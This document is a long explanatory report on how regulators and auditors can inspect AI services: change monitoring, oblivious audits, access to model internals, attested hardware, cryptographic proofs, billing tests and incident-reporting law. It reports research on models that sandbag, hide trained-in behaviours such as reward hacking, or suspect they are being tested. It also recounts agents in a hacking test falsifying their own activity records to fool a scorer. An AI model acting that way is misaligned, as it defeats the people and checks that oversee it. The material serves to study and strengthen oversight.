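A year of hourly checks would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints this way for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, returned the probabilities the method needs.

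A method published in 2026 by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues avoids this problem. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the model's answer. With randomness turned down as far as possible, the model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing. The inspector needs only the text of the answers, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods. The researchers tried it on 131 endpoints.

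Both methods can flag a harmless software upgrade, and neither shows whether the model has become more dangerous. They may also miss changes to a filter that acts only on certain requests. For example, a provider could remove its filter for questions about weapons without affecting the answer to "x". An inspector who relies on these methods should also send a small, changing set of safety questions.

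### Hiding the inspector's questions

All these methods are weaker if the provider can recognise the inspector's requests. Godinot and colleagues studied this problem in models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. In an ordinary audit of 400 cases split equally between two groups, a provider could hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers.

Their solution is an "oblivious" audit, in which the provider never learns which answers the auditor reads:

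1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large list of cases.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so that it can't change them later without detection.
3. The auditor picks a random sample and fetches those answers with an encrypted request, which hides from the provider which entries it is reading.
4. The auditor calculates how differently the model treats the two groups.

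The provider can still falsify answers before it commits to them. To catch this, the auditor includes some check cases whose genuine answers it already knows, for example because it got them through the provider's public service. The chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − *q* × share of answers falsified)^*k*,

where *k* is the number of check cases and *q* is the chance that the provider fails to recognise one. The check cases also connect the audit to the service people use. Without them, the provider could run a better-behaved model on the whole list.

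In an experiment on predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, Godinot and colleagues calculated that a provider would have to give 39 false answers to hide half of a racial gap in an ordinary audit, and 156 in an oblivious one. With 50 check cases, the oblivious audit raised the chance of catching the provider from 68% to 90%, but with five it raised the chance only from 11% to 21%. In a test on hate speech where one group made up 8% of the cases, the chance would have been less than 3% even with 50 check cases.

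The 90% figure may be too optimistic. It assumes that the provider removes the gap from the entire list to be safe. The proof shows that this many changes would be enough to pass, but doesn't show that they are all needed. A provider willing to accept roughly even odds of failing would need only about 78 false answers. On a list twice as long as the ordinary audit's, that is the same share of false answers as before, so the chance of catching the provider would still be 68%.

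Fetching one answer from a one-gigabyte database with an encrypted request took only about an eighth of a second. Most of the extra work falls on the provider, which had to run its model on twice as many cases as the auditor read. The provider must also cooperate, and the agreed list must resemble real use, because the provider sees every case on it and can prepare for all of them.

Nobody has yet shown that the oblivious audit works for chatbots. Two honest answers to the same question may use different words, so a check case can't rely on an exact match. A regulator would probably have to combine the audit with a two-sample test, and people or software would still have to grade the answers.

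### How often to inspect

If a provider changes a model every six weeks, a yearly test matches the version in use for six weeks of the year. On average, the inspector tests a version halfway through its six weeks, so the result stays current for about three more weeks. Yet Facchini notes that New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year.

Some services change less often. In Chauvin and colleagues' hourly monitoring, the hosting company Fireworks had the highest rate, about 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Chutes, which had the most endpoints, had about 0.8, and four of the ten companies had only one change between them. If changes occur at random, an endpoint has an 11% chance of going a year without one at Fireworks' rate and a 45% chance at Chutes' rate.

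The next table assumes a change every six weeks, which makes about nine versions a year.

| When inspectors test | Versions tested in a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 of 9 | The result is soon out of date |
| Every three months | 4 of 9 | The provider knows when to prepare |
| After each major update | All those the provider counts as major | The provider decides what counts |
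| On 12 random days, unannounced | About 7 of 9 | Short-lived problems can slip through |
| Continuously | All 9, if the monitor notices each change | Many alarms, and little information about safety |

Inspections on fixed dates are the easiest to plan, but they suit governance reviews better than checks on a filter that an engineer can switch off in a minute.

China's standard uses the third approach. The State Administration for Market Regulation requires companies to have a procedure for repeating their in-house safety assessment after "important" updates, but doesn't define "important". Assessors check whether the company has a record of an assessment after each important update, but the instructions for this check don't require them to repeat any of the tests. A company that calls few updates important will have few records to show.

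A stricter rule that required a full assessment after every change would give companies a good reason to put off safety fixes. The same standard tells them to update their lists of forbidden keywords at least once a week, and people would have to grade 1,000 answers again after each update. A short test for small changes and a full one for new weights would be more practical.

Unannounced tests make it harder for a provider to prepare for inspection. Inspectors can buy ordinary accounts and ask questions that resemble normal use. These tests can still miss brief changes. If a provider relaxes a filter for two weeks of the year to cope with heavy traffic, one test on a random day has only a 4% chance of falling in that period, and twelve such tests have about a 38% chance that at least one will. When the provider has to know about a test, as in a formal EU evaluation, the Commission can have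 logging switched off, which gives some protection.

Continuous monitoring would probably detect a change that lasted two weeks if it affected the answers being monitored. The threshold has to be strict, because an hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year for each endpoint. A regulator could use the cheap monitor to decide when to run a larger test, and add a few unannounced tests for changes the monitor would miss.

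Companies that build products on someone else's model need a similar system, because they are often responsible for a service they don't fully control. Chishti and colleagues suggest that these companies write down what the model must and mustn't do, test the riskiest uses separately, and block an update until it passes. In early trials on several model versions, targeted tests revealed problems that didn't show up in the overall scores. But a company can block an update only while the provider still offers the old version, and Facchini's findings on notice periods suggest that this may not be for long.

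### Tying a result to a version

An inspection report should identify exactly what the inspector tested. The simplest way is to give a fixed identifier, a model name that the provider promises never to reuse for another version. Four of the six companies whose documents Facchini read offer such names, but only Anthropic makes the promise without restrictions. Its promise still doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. GPT-4.1's answers changed even though it had a fixed identifier.

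Facchini proposes that every answer should come with a record of the model requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the version. The fingerprint could be a cryptographic hash of the model's files. To describe the whole service, the provider would need to log hashes of the filters, system instructions and settings as well as the weights. An inspector could then see which day a filter changed and whether that was before or after a complaint.

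A hash changes completely after even a trivial edit, so an inspector can't use it to judge whether a new version is more dangerous. And because the provider writes the log, it could record the hash of an approved model while running another. Special hardware that certifies which software it is running could make this harder.

A stored copy allows a more independent check. At the time of the inspection, the provider could put the weights, filters, instructions and settings into secure storage, perhaps on its own premises, and give the inspector the hashes. Months later, the inspector could use the hashes to check that nobody had altered the copy, then run it and compare its answers with those from the live service. This would allow Gao and colleagues' test on closed models. If the answers differed, the inspector could repeat the original safety questions on both versions to see whether the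 change had made the service worse.

Providers may keep old versions of a model even though stored weights are a target for thieves and large models take up a lot of space. Anthropic says in its documentation that it will preserve model weights for the company's lifetime. A regulator could require providers to keep the weights of any version that has passed inspection, at least until the result expires.

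Inspectors must also record the exact questions, the settings, the time of each request and the grading rules. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts because the 2025 file had survived, but the software hadn't saved the name of the model that answered that year.

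## Access to the inside of a model

Besides asking a model questions, inspectors who hold a copy of it can examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and train it further to see what changes. The European Commission can demand this kind of access by law, but experiments have produced conflicting results on how much it helps, and providers have good reasons to resist it.

### What each kind of access adds

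Inspectors who have a model's weights can run it on their own computers as often as they like, without the provider seeing their questions. They can also calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the answer. A program can use the gradients to search for a prompt that makes the model break its rules, instead of trying prompts blindly. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) report in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts that researchers had first found this way on open-weight models. Such prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

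Activations can reveal what information a model has picked up from a conversation, even if the model doesn't mention it. Casper and colleagues give the example of an inspector who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters its users' political views. Asking the chatbot questions may not produce any examples of flattery, even if it does flatter users. But if no program could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model would have little basis for treating the two differently. That would be better evidence against flattery than a list of harmless answers. The inspector would still need to try several programs, because one could fail where another succeeded.

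Fine-tuning helps inspectors find abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be able to, and further training on a few examples can remove most of its refusals. Inspectors learn from the result what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a customer could do if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service.

Source code and internal documents explain how the rest of the service works. Inspectors can use them to test the model and its filters separately, and to find out which risks the provider's own tests left out. The code contains almost nothing about what the model has learned, which is stored in the weights.

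### The argument that questions aren't enough

Casper and colleagues conclude that outside access, which lets inspectors only query a model and read its outputs, is too weak for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so inspectors mostly find the problems they thought to look for. A model could behave well until it meets a rare trigger phrase that nobody tried. Inspectors also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. A provider that learns the test questions can train the model to do well on them. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve these problems, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

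The paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiments. Some of its best evidence comes from image recognition, where gradients work especially well. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are harder to use on text and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least outside access. Testing a system from the outside shows how it behaves in practice, and it works on any kind of model. This position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since the minimum may still be too little for some purposes.

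A test on medical models suggests that querying a simple model can be enough to find its flaws. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 copies with a planted flaw, such as underestimating the risk for one group. GPT-6 Astra, which could only send in patient data and read the predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. It also wrote simplified versions of the models. For two neural networks with no planted flaw, these versions matched the original predictions about equally well whether GPT-6 Astra had the weights (0.951, where 1 is a perfect match) or not (0.947).

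However, of the problems it reported that a program could check, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had set in advance, and 15% weren't in the model at all. The experiment also didn't test whether access to weights helped find flaws. These models had only 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, while a chatbot has to handle anything a user types.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

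Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access by varying it along with the number of queries and the computing power available to the auditor. They used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor, training it on examples with known answers and testing it on new ones. They measured computing power by the number of weights in the probe. They ran each combination of access, queries and computing power 64 times with different random choices.

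In the first task, the probe had to estimate the fairness gap in each of 1,650 small classifiers. The gap was the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Each classifier used five inputs, one of which marked the person's group. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries at a time.

The second task used 1,500 similar classifiers and a dishonest developer. For half the examples, the developer passed off the classifier's response to one input as its response to another. The researchers chose substitutes that were wrong but looked about as confident as the real responses.

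The third task was to detect lies by four language models: Mistral (24 billion weights), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a system instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

The table shows how much each resource helped. For fairness, a lower error is better. For the other tasks, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

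| Task | More queries or examples | Larger probe | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smaller probes | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Manipulated responses | Helped up to about 100 queries per classifier | Little effect beyond the smallest probes | Average score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Lies | Score rose by 0.17 without activations and 0.06 with them | Score rose by at most 0.035 | First layer of activations added 0.13 on average, and each further layer 0.01 or less |

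Access to the inside of the model added little in the fairness task because the fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who can collect enough outputs can estimate it without that access.

In the manipulation task, a probe that saw only the final yes-or-no predictions couldn't detect the substituted input, however many queries it made, because either prediction was plausible. The activations revealed the substitution, especially those closest to the input. Goyal and colleagues gave the probe genuine activations from the substituted input, so they didn't test a developer who also invents false activations. An inspector with the weights could more simply run the model on the original input and compare the results.

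Auditors looking for lies could partly make up for a lack of access to activations with more data. With 3,000 conversations but no activations, the probe scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 conversations and one layer of activations, it scored 0.92. A regulator that can't get activations might therefore negotiate for thirty times as many examples and detect lies almost as well. With both 3,000 conversations and one layer of activations, the probe scored 0.98.

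The value of access also varied between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when it used the text alone, so full access helped much more on Mistral. An access rule based on tests of one model might work poorly for another.

The probes' average score with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie. In one of the new settings, where models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more examples often made the probes worse at detecting new lies, perhaps because they had learned to recognise the instruction to deceive instead of deception in general.

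### Searching for hidden behaviour

Researchers also compare kinds of access through auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a secret behaviour and another tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues held such a game with four teams in 2025. The model's secret was a form of reward hacking, which means seeking a high score from the system that grades a model in training instead of doing the job properly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered it. Goyal and colleagues report that the team limited to an API did not.

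The game supports the case for deeper access but doesn't show that looking inside the model was what helped, because Goyal and colleagues compare a team that had both the weights and the training data with a team that had neither. Anthropic's later paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that, in the company's own auditing games, earlier tools for studying activations had helped by leading auditors back to the training data that caused the behaviour. An inspector may therefore learn as much from the data as from the weights.

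*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another game, in which investigators looked for models that hide their abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The team, mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. Investigators spent 160 working hours reading answers, trying different prompts and examining activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and labelling all three honest models as sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which they could also fine-tune the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

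Fine-tuning was still the most useful method. Training on a single correct example restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A regulator that only needs to know how dangerous a model is could measure its abilities after fine-tuning, without determining whether it had been sandbagging.

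The study had only one team of investigators and ten models, including those in a practice game, which is too few to give a reliable success rate. Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to underperform, which may make them harder or easier to catch than a model that learned to underperform by itself.

For the much larger *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to disclose that behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the behaviour.

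With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. One of them used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. This raised success to 58%. Tools that used the model's internal activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession.

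This is good evidence that deeper access doesn't always help, but it doesn't show that an ordinary account is enough. Most chat services don't let users give the model raw text to continue or write the start of its reply, so inspectors would need the provider to open a special interface. The results also depend on the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a fairly small model. It sometimes had useful evidence but failed to interpret it. When it investigated a model that secretly cheated on programming tests, one tool's output pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

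Anthropic's 2026 game gave clearer evidence in favour of internal access. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. The game tested a new tool made from two copies of a model. One copy is trained to describe the model's activations in words, and the other to reconstruct the activations from the description. A description scores well if the reconstruction is close to the original. An auditor with this tool but without the training data discovered the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but the rate was below 3% without the tool, even when the auditor had other tools for studying activations.

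### Internal evidence in an official finding

A regulator that wants to fine a provider needs evidence that will hold up in court, and tools for interpreting a model's internals don't yet provide it on their own. Anthropic warns that the descriptions its interpretability tool produces can be wrong. One description included a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. An inspector can catch such an error by reading the text, but has no comparable way to check a description of a model as intending to deceive someone.

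False positives are also common when an auditor expects to find hidden behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an automated auditor on 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model with no hidden behaviour added. When the answers were to direct questions about hidden behaviour, the auditor correctly reported none in only 8% of trials. It usually reported a nonexistent goal of keeping users engaged. With two other styles of question, it was right about half the time. The auditor had only the model's answers, so these errors don't reflect a fault in tools that read activations. But inspectors using any method should first test it on harmless models and publish its false positive rate.

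Another weakness is that researchers mostly test these tools on behaviours they planted themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether success carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. On *AuditBench*, average success across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending only on the training method. An inspector doesn't know which of these cases a commercial model resembles.

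Internal evidence is already useful for deciding what to investigate. In one *AuditBench* case, a tool detected concepts related to AI regulation and criticism of government in a model's activations. The agent then asked the model about specific laws and found that it was biased against regulating AI. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with the tool, compared with 1 of 16 using ordinary chat. The model's answers are much stronger evidence than its activations, because a court can read them and another expert can repeat the questions.

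Activations can also give inspectors reason to doubt the results of an ordinary test. Anthropic's tool found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. If these readings are right, good behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to behaviour in use.

### What providers could lose

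Providers worry most about their weights leaking. Keeping the weights on the provider's computers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Casper and colleagues point out that some calculations involving weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct the model, while revealing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless. They suggest letting providers object to specific requests and having a third party settle disputes.

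Code and training methods are trade secrets, and an auditor who has seen them may later work for a competitor. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from each other. Financial auditors already see confidential information under contracts and professional rules that punish leaks, and American law restricts their conflicts of interest.

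Inspection can also expose users' private information. Logs of real conversations may contain medical details or business plans, and descriptions of the activations those conversations produced may contain them too. Inspectors can avoid much of this risk by writing their own prompts, but they then learn less about how people use the service.

### Secure rooms and embedded evaluators

The simplest safeguard is to have inspectors work in a secure room at the provider's offices, where they can examine the model but can't take it away. This works for models of any size because the provider's computers run them. Casper and colleagues compare the arrangement with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries.

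The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in worked in a similar way at OpenAI's offices, but couldn't query the main model involved. A secure room's usefulness depends on what inspectors can access there. The skilled labour needed is also expensive. As a rough guide, Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit based mainly on direct evidence costs about $1 million or more.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much of the access that its staff have. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on this kind of evaluation. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Embedded evaluators have time to learn how the company works, but they have a reason not to upset it if it can end the arrangement.

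Inspectors could also work remotely through a research API that runs their analysis without releasing the weights. In one version, the provider gives them a mock model for developing their tests, then runs the finished tests on the real one. This protects the weights well, but inspectors have to trust the provider to run the tests on the right model.

### Audits in attested hardware

Special hardware can remove some of that trust. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to build a prototype that works as follows:

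1. The hardware starts a known program and signs a fingerprint of it with a secret key that nobody can extract.
2. The provider and the auditor check the signature. The provider then sends its encrypted weights and the auditor its encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secrets.
3. The sealed program runs the test and publishes the result with fingerprints of the model and the test.
4. When people later use the model in a similar environment, the hardware can certify that the answer came from the model with that result.

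The fourth step ties the inspected model to the served one, which an ordinary report can't do.

The prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights, compressed to fit the available memory. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor that has no sealed environment. A test of 1,000 questions with 300-token answers would cost only about $17 but take nearly two days. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times.

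The hardware can certify that the compressed model came from the uncompressed one, but not that the two behave alike. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model got 51.4% of questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one.

Everyone also has to trust the company that made the hardware, here Amazon. Researchers have found ways to attack several such systems. Running the audit on hardware from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also make the weights easier to steal, because breaking into one system would be enough to leak them.

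### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Zero-knowledge proofs could also let a provider prove a test result without revealing the weights or asking anyone to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof.

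*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends this to training data. The provider commits to both the data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then ask for any calculation on the data, such as a search for a copyrighted work, and receive the result with a proof. The data and weights stay secret, but the provider must disclose the model's architecture.

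Proofs used to be practical only for small models, but they have improved quickly. The table draws on *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). Anthropic built FlashProve.

| System | Largest model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes per answer | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
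| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion, with more limited trials on larger models | About 450 seconds per response | Designed to, but part of the security proof is unfinished |

Proving 1,000 answers of 4,096 tokens each with Sable would cost $64, or 6.4 cents per answer, and take about 26 hours on one graphics chip. A regulator could afford that for an occasional test. Proving every answer to every user would be much harder, since a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. Sable also suits only models whose weights are already public, because about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

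*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a method that checks activations along a path through the network instead of the whole calculation. It takes milliseconds on a model for which zkLLM needs 388 seconds, but its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, where it must remain possible to check the evidence without trusting any hardware. For a constant stream of requests, it instead recommends attested hardware or proofs of a sample.

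Researchers have also applied proofs of training to larger models than the network with 10 million weights they used in 2024. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 130.6 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. That time covers a single check on 512 tokens, a tiny part of such a model's training data.

### What a proof certifies

In Solberg's notation, a proof of an answer certifies that

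*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *y* is the answer, *F* the stated calculation, *W* the committed weights, *x* the prompt and *r* the random numbers used to choose words. If the provider used different weights or changed the answer, it would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

Ordinary chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so Sable and FlashProve produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In one test, Sable's version and the original model ranked the same token as most likely at 86.3% of positions. If the provider serves the original to its users, the proof covers a similar model rather than the one they use.

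FlashProve-Next instead checks random samples of the original calculation and allows for rounding. But at its default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Limiting the skipped share to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much work to prove. Song explains that the proof shows only that the provider has a record of a valid calculation, not which machine did it or when.

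The equation doesn't cover the quality of the test. A provider could prove that its model passed 1,000 questions even if it chose mostly easy ones. If the proof also covers an automated grader, it shows that the grader produced those grades, but the grades may be wrong. A proof that a dataset contains no exact copy of a novel doesn't rule out a copy with a few changed words. Filters outside *F* could also make the live service safer or more dangerous than the model in the proof.

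Inspectors can prevent some of this by writing the questions themselves and revealing them only after the provider has committed to the weights. The provider then can't choose easy questions or train the committed model on the ones it receives.

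## Operating records, incident reports and investigations on site

Inspectors need the records that a service produces while it runs to find out what has happened to its users and whether the company's staff knew about any problems. Testing a model can't establish either, even when inspectors have confirmed that it is the model that users get. A test may show that a chatbot gives bad advice in 2% of conversations about self-harm, but not how many such conversations take place.

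### What a running service leaves behind

| Record | What inspectors can learn from it | Who else may hold a copy or a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | How often people ask about a subject, and what the model answered on a given day | Users who saved their conversations |
| Filter decisions | How often a filter blocked a request, and whether staff overrode it | Testers who sent requests of their own |
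| Complaints | Which harms people noticed, and when the company first heard of them | The people who complained |
| Billing records | How much each customer used, and which model they paid for | The customer |
| Change logs | When a filter, an instruction or a model version changed | Outsiders who monitor the service's answers |
| Internal messages | Who knew about a risk, and what they decided | Employees, including whistleblowers |

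The last column matters because the provider writes or stores everything listed in the first. A log entry that matches a user's own copy is much better evidence than one that only the provider holds.

Inspectors learn most by combining records. Suppose complaints about a chatbot's medical advice begin on 3 March. The change log shows that an engineer relaxed a filter on 1 March, and a colleague had warned about the change in a message the day before. The complaints alone show only that users were unhappy, but with the other two records an inspector can argue that the company probably caused the problem and knew the risk.

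### Checking a bill

Billing is a simple case where statistical tests can check what a provider reports. Many AI companies charge by the token, but a customer sees only the finished text, not how the model divided it into tokens. "Morocco" could be one token or three ("Mor", "oc" and "co"), so a dishonest provider could generate one token, report three and charge three times as much.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, propose a test for this:

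1. The auditor sends the service a randomly chosen prompt and receives an answer, with the tokens that the provider says the model used.
2. Using the model's probabilities for each next token, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly that text.
3. The auditor subtracts the estimate from the reported number. The result is the evidence, *E*.
4. The auditor updates a running score, which starts at 1: new score = old score × (1 + *λ* × *E*). The number *λ* sets how heavily each answer counts.
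5. If the score passes 1/*α*, the auditor flags the provider. The number *α* is the accepted risk of a false alarm, so for a 5% risk the threshold is 20.

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps betting that the provider overcharges. If the provider is honest, the evidence averages zero and the bets are fair, so the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. It tends to grow if the provider is dishonest. For example, if *λ* is 0.05 and every answer contains two extra tokens, each answer raises the score by 10%, and it passes 20 after 32 answers. The auditor can check the score after every answer and stop as soon as it is high enough, whereas checking an ordinary test this often would produce too many false alarms.

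In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the test caught several kinds of overcharging within about 70 answers, and it flagged honest providers less than 5% of the time. Smaller overcharges take longer to detect.

The auditor needs the next-token probabilities. Anyone can calculate them for an open-weight model, but for a closed one the provider has to supply them, either voluntarily or because a regulator demands it. The auditor also sends its own prompts, so a provider that recognised them could bill the auditor honestly and overcharge everyone else. A regulator might avoid this by running the same test on real customers' past bills, if the provider had stored the prompts, answers, token lists and model version. The test doesn't cover the hidden reasoning that some models write before answering, which customers pay for but can't read.

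### Duties to report incidents

No regulator can read the logs of every service, so some laws require providers to come forward when something goes wrong. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must tell the AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
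- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI have two days to file a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, five on a serious cybersecurity breach, ten on a death and fifteen on most other serious harm.

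California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

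- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm (the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident)
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

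Under these definitions, a company whose weights were stolen would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt or a catastrophe followed.

The break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of the law. On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The first three definitions require injury, death or a catastrophe, so they don't apply. The fourth is closer, because the agents falsified parts of their own activity records. Outside investigators reported this 16 days after Snow spoke.

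The law excludes behaviour only in evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", although Goyal and colleagues describe it as excluding behaviour in any evaluation. The agents were taking a test of hacking, not of deception, so the exclusion may not apply. The incident may still fall outside the law because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, and someone would also have to show that their deception made a catastrophe more likely. The developer judges these questions first, since it decides whether to file a report.

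A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, since too many minor reports could make the important ones harder to spot. But a report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, so a somewhat wider definition would add little work for companies. The same break-in fits more easily under the EU code, whose category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, although lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing.

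The public will learn little from California's reports. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests, and from January 2027 the Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary without company names. Officials may also pass on individual reports, but companies' trade secrets may be blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025). Few companies train models this large, so a summary vague enough to hide their identities may not be very informative.

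*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent oversight and let the state order an emergency shutdown. These proposals are not law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the basic design of SB 53, in which companies choose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. It also says California must ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

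### Complaints from the public

People outside the company can also report problems. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a portal that accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents from anyone. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review the public's. Under China's Interim Measures, providers must run a complaints procedure, and users have the right to complain to the authorities. The CAC opened a public complaint channel in June 2026.

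Complaints are valuable because the provider didn't write them. But their number is a poor measure of how common a problem is, since 500 people may complain about one answer that spread on social media. People also complain only about problems they notice. A user can report a chatbot that encouraged a crime, but is unlikely to know that it gives worse answers to people with foreign names.

Regulators can check a provider's complaint file against their own. If 40 people say they complained to both the regulator and the provider, and the provider's file contains only 25 of those complaints, the provider has lost or left out more than a third. It may have lost or left out other complaints too.

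### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed public investigation of an AI incident so far. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They accepted no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

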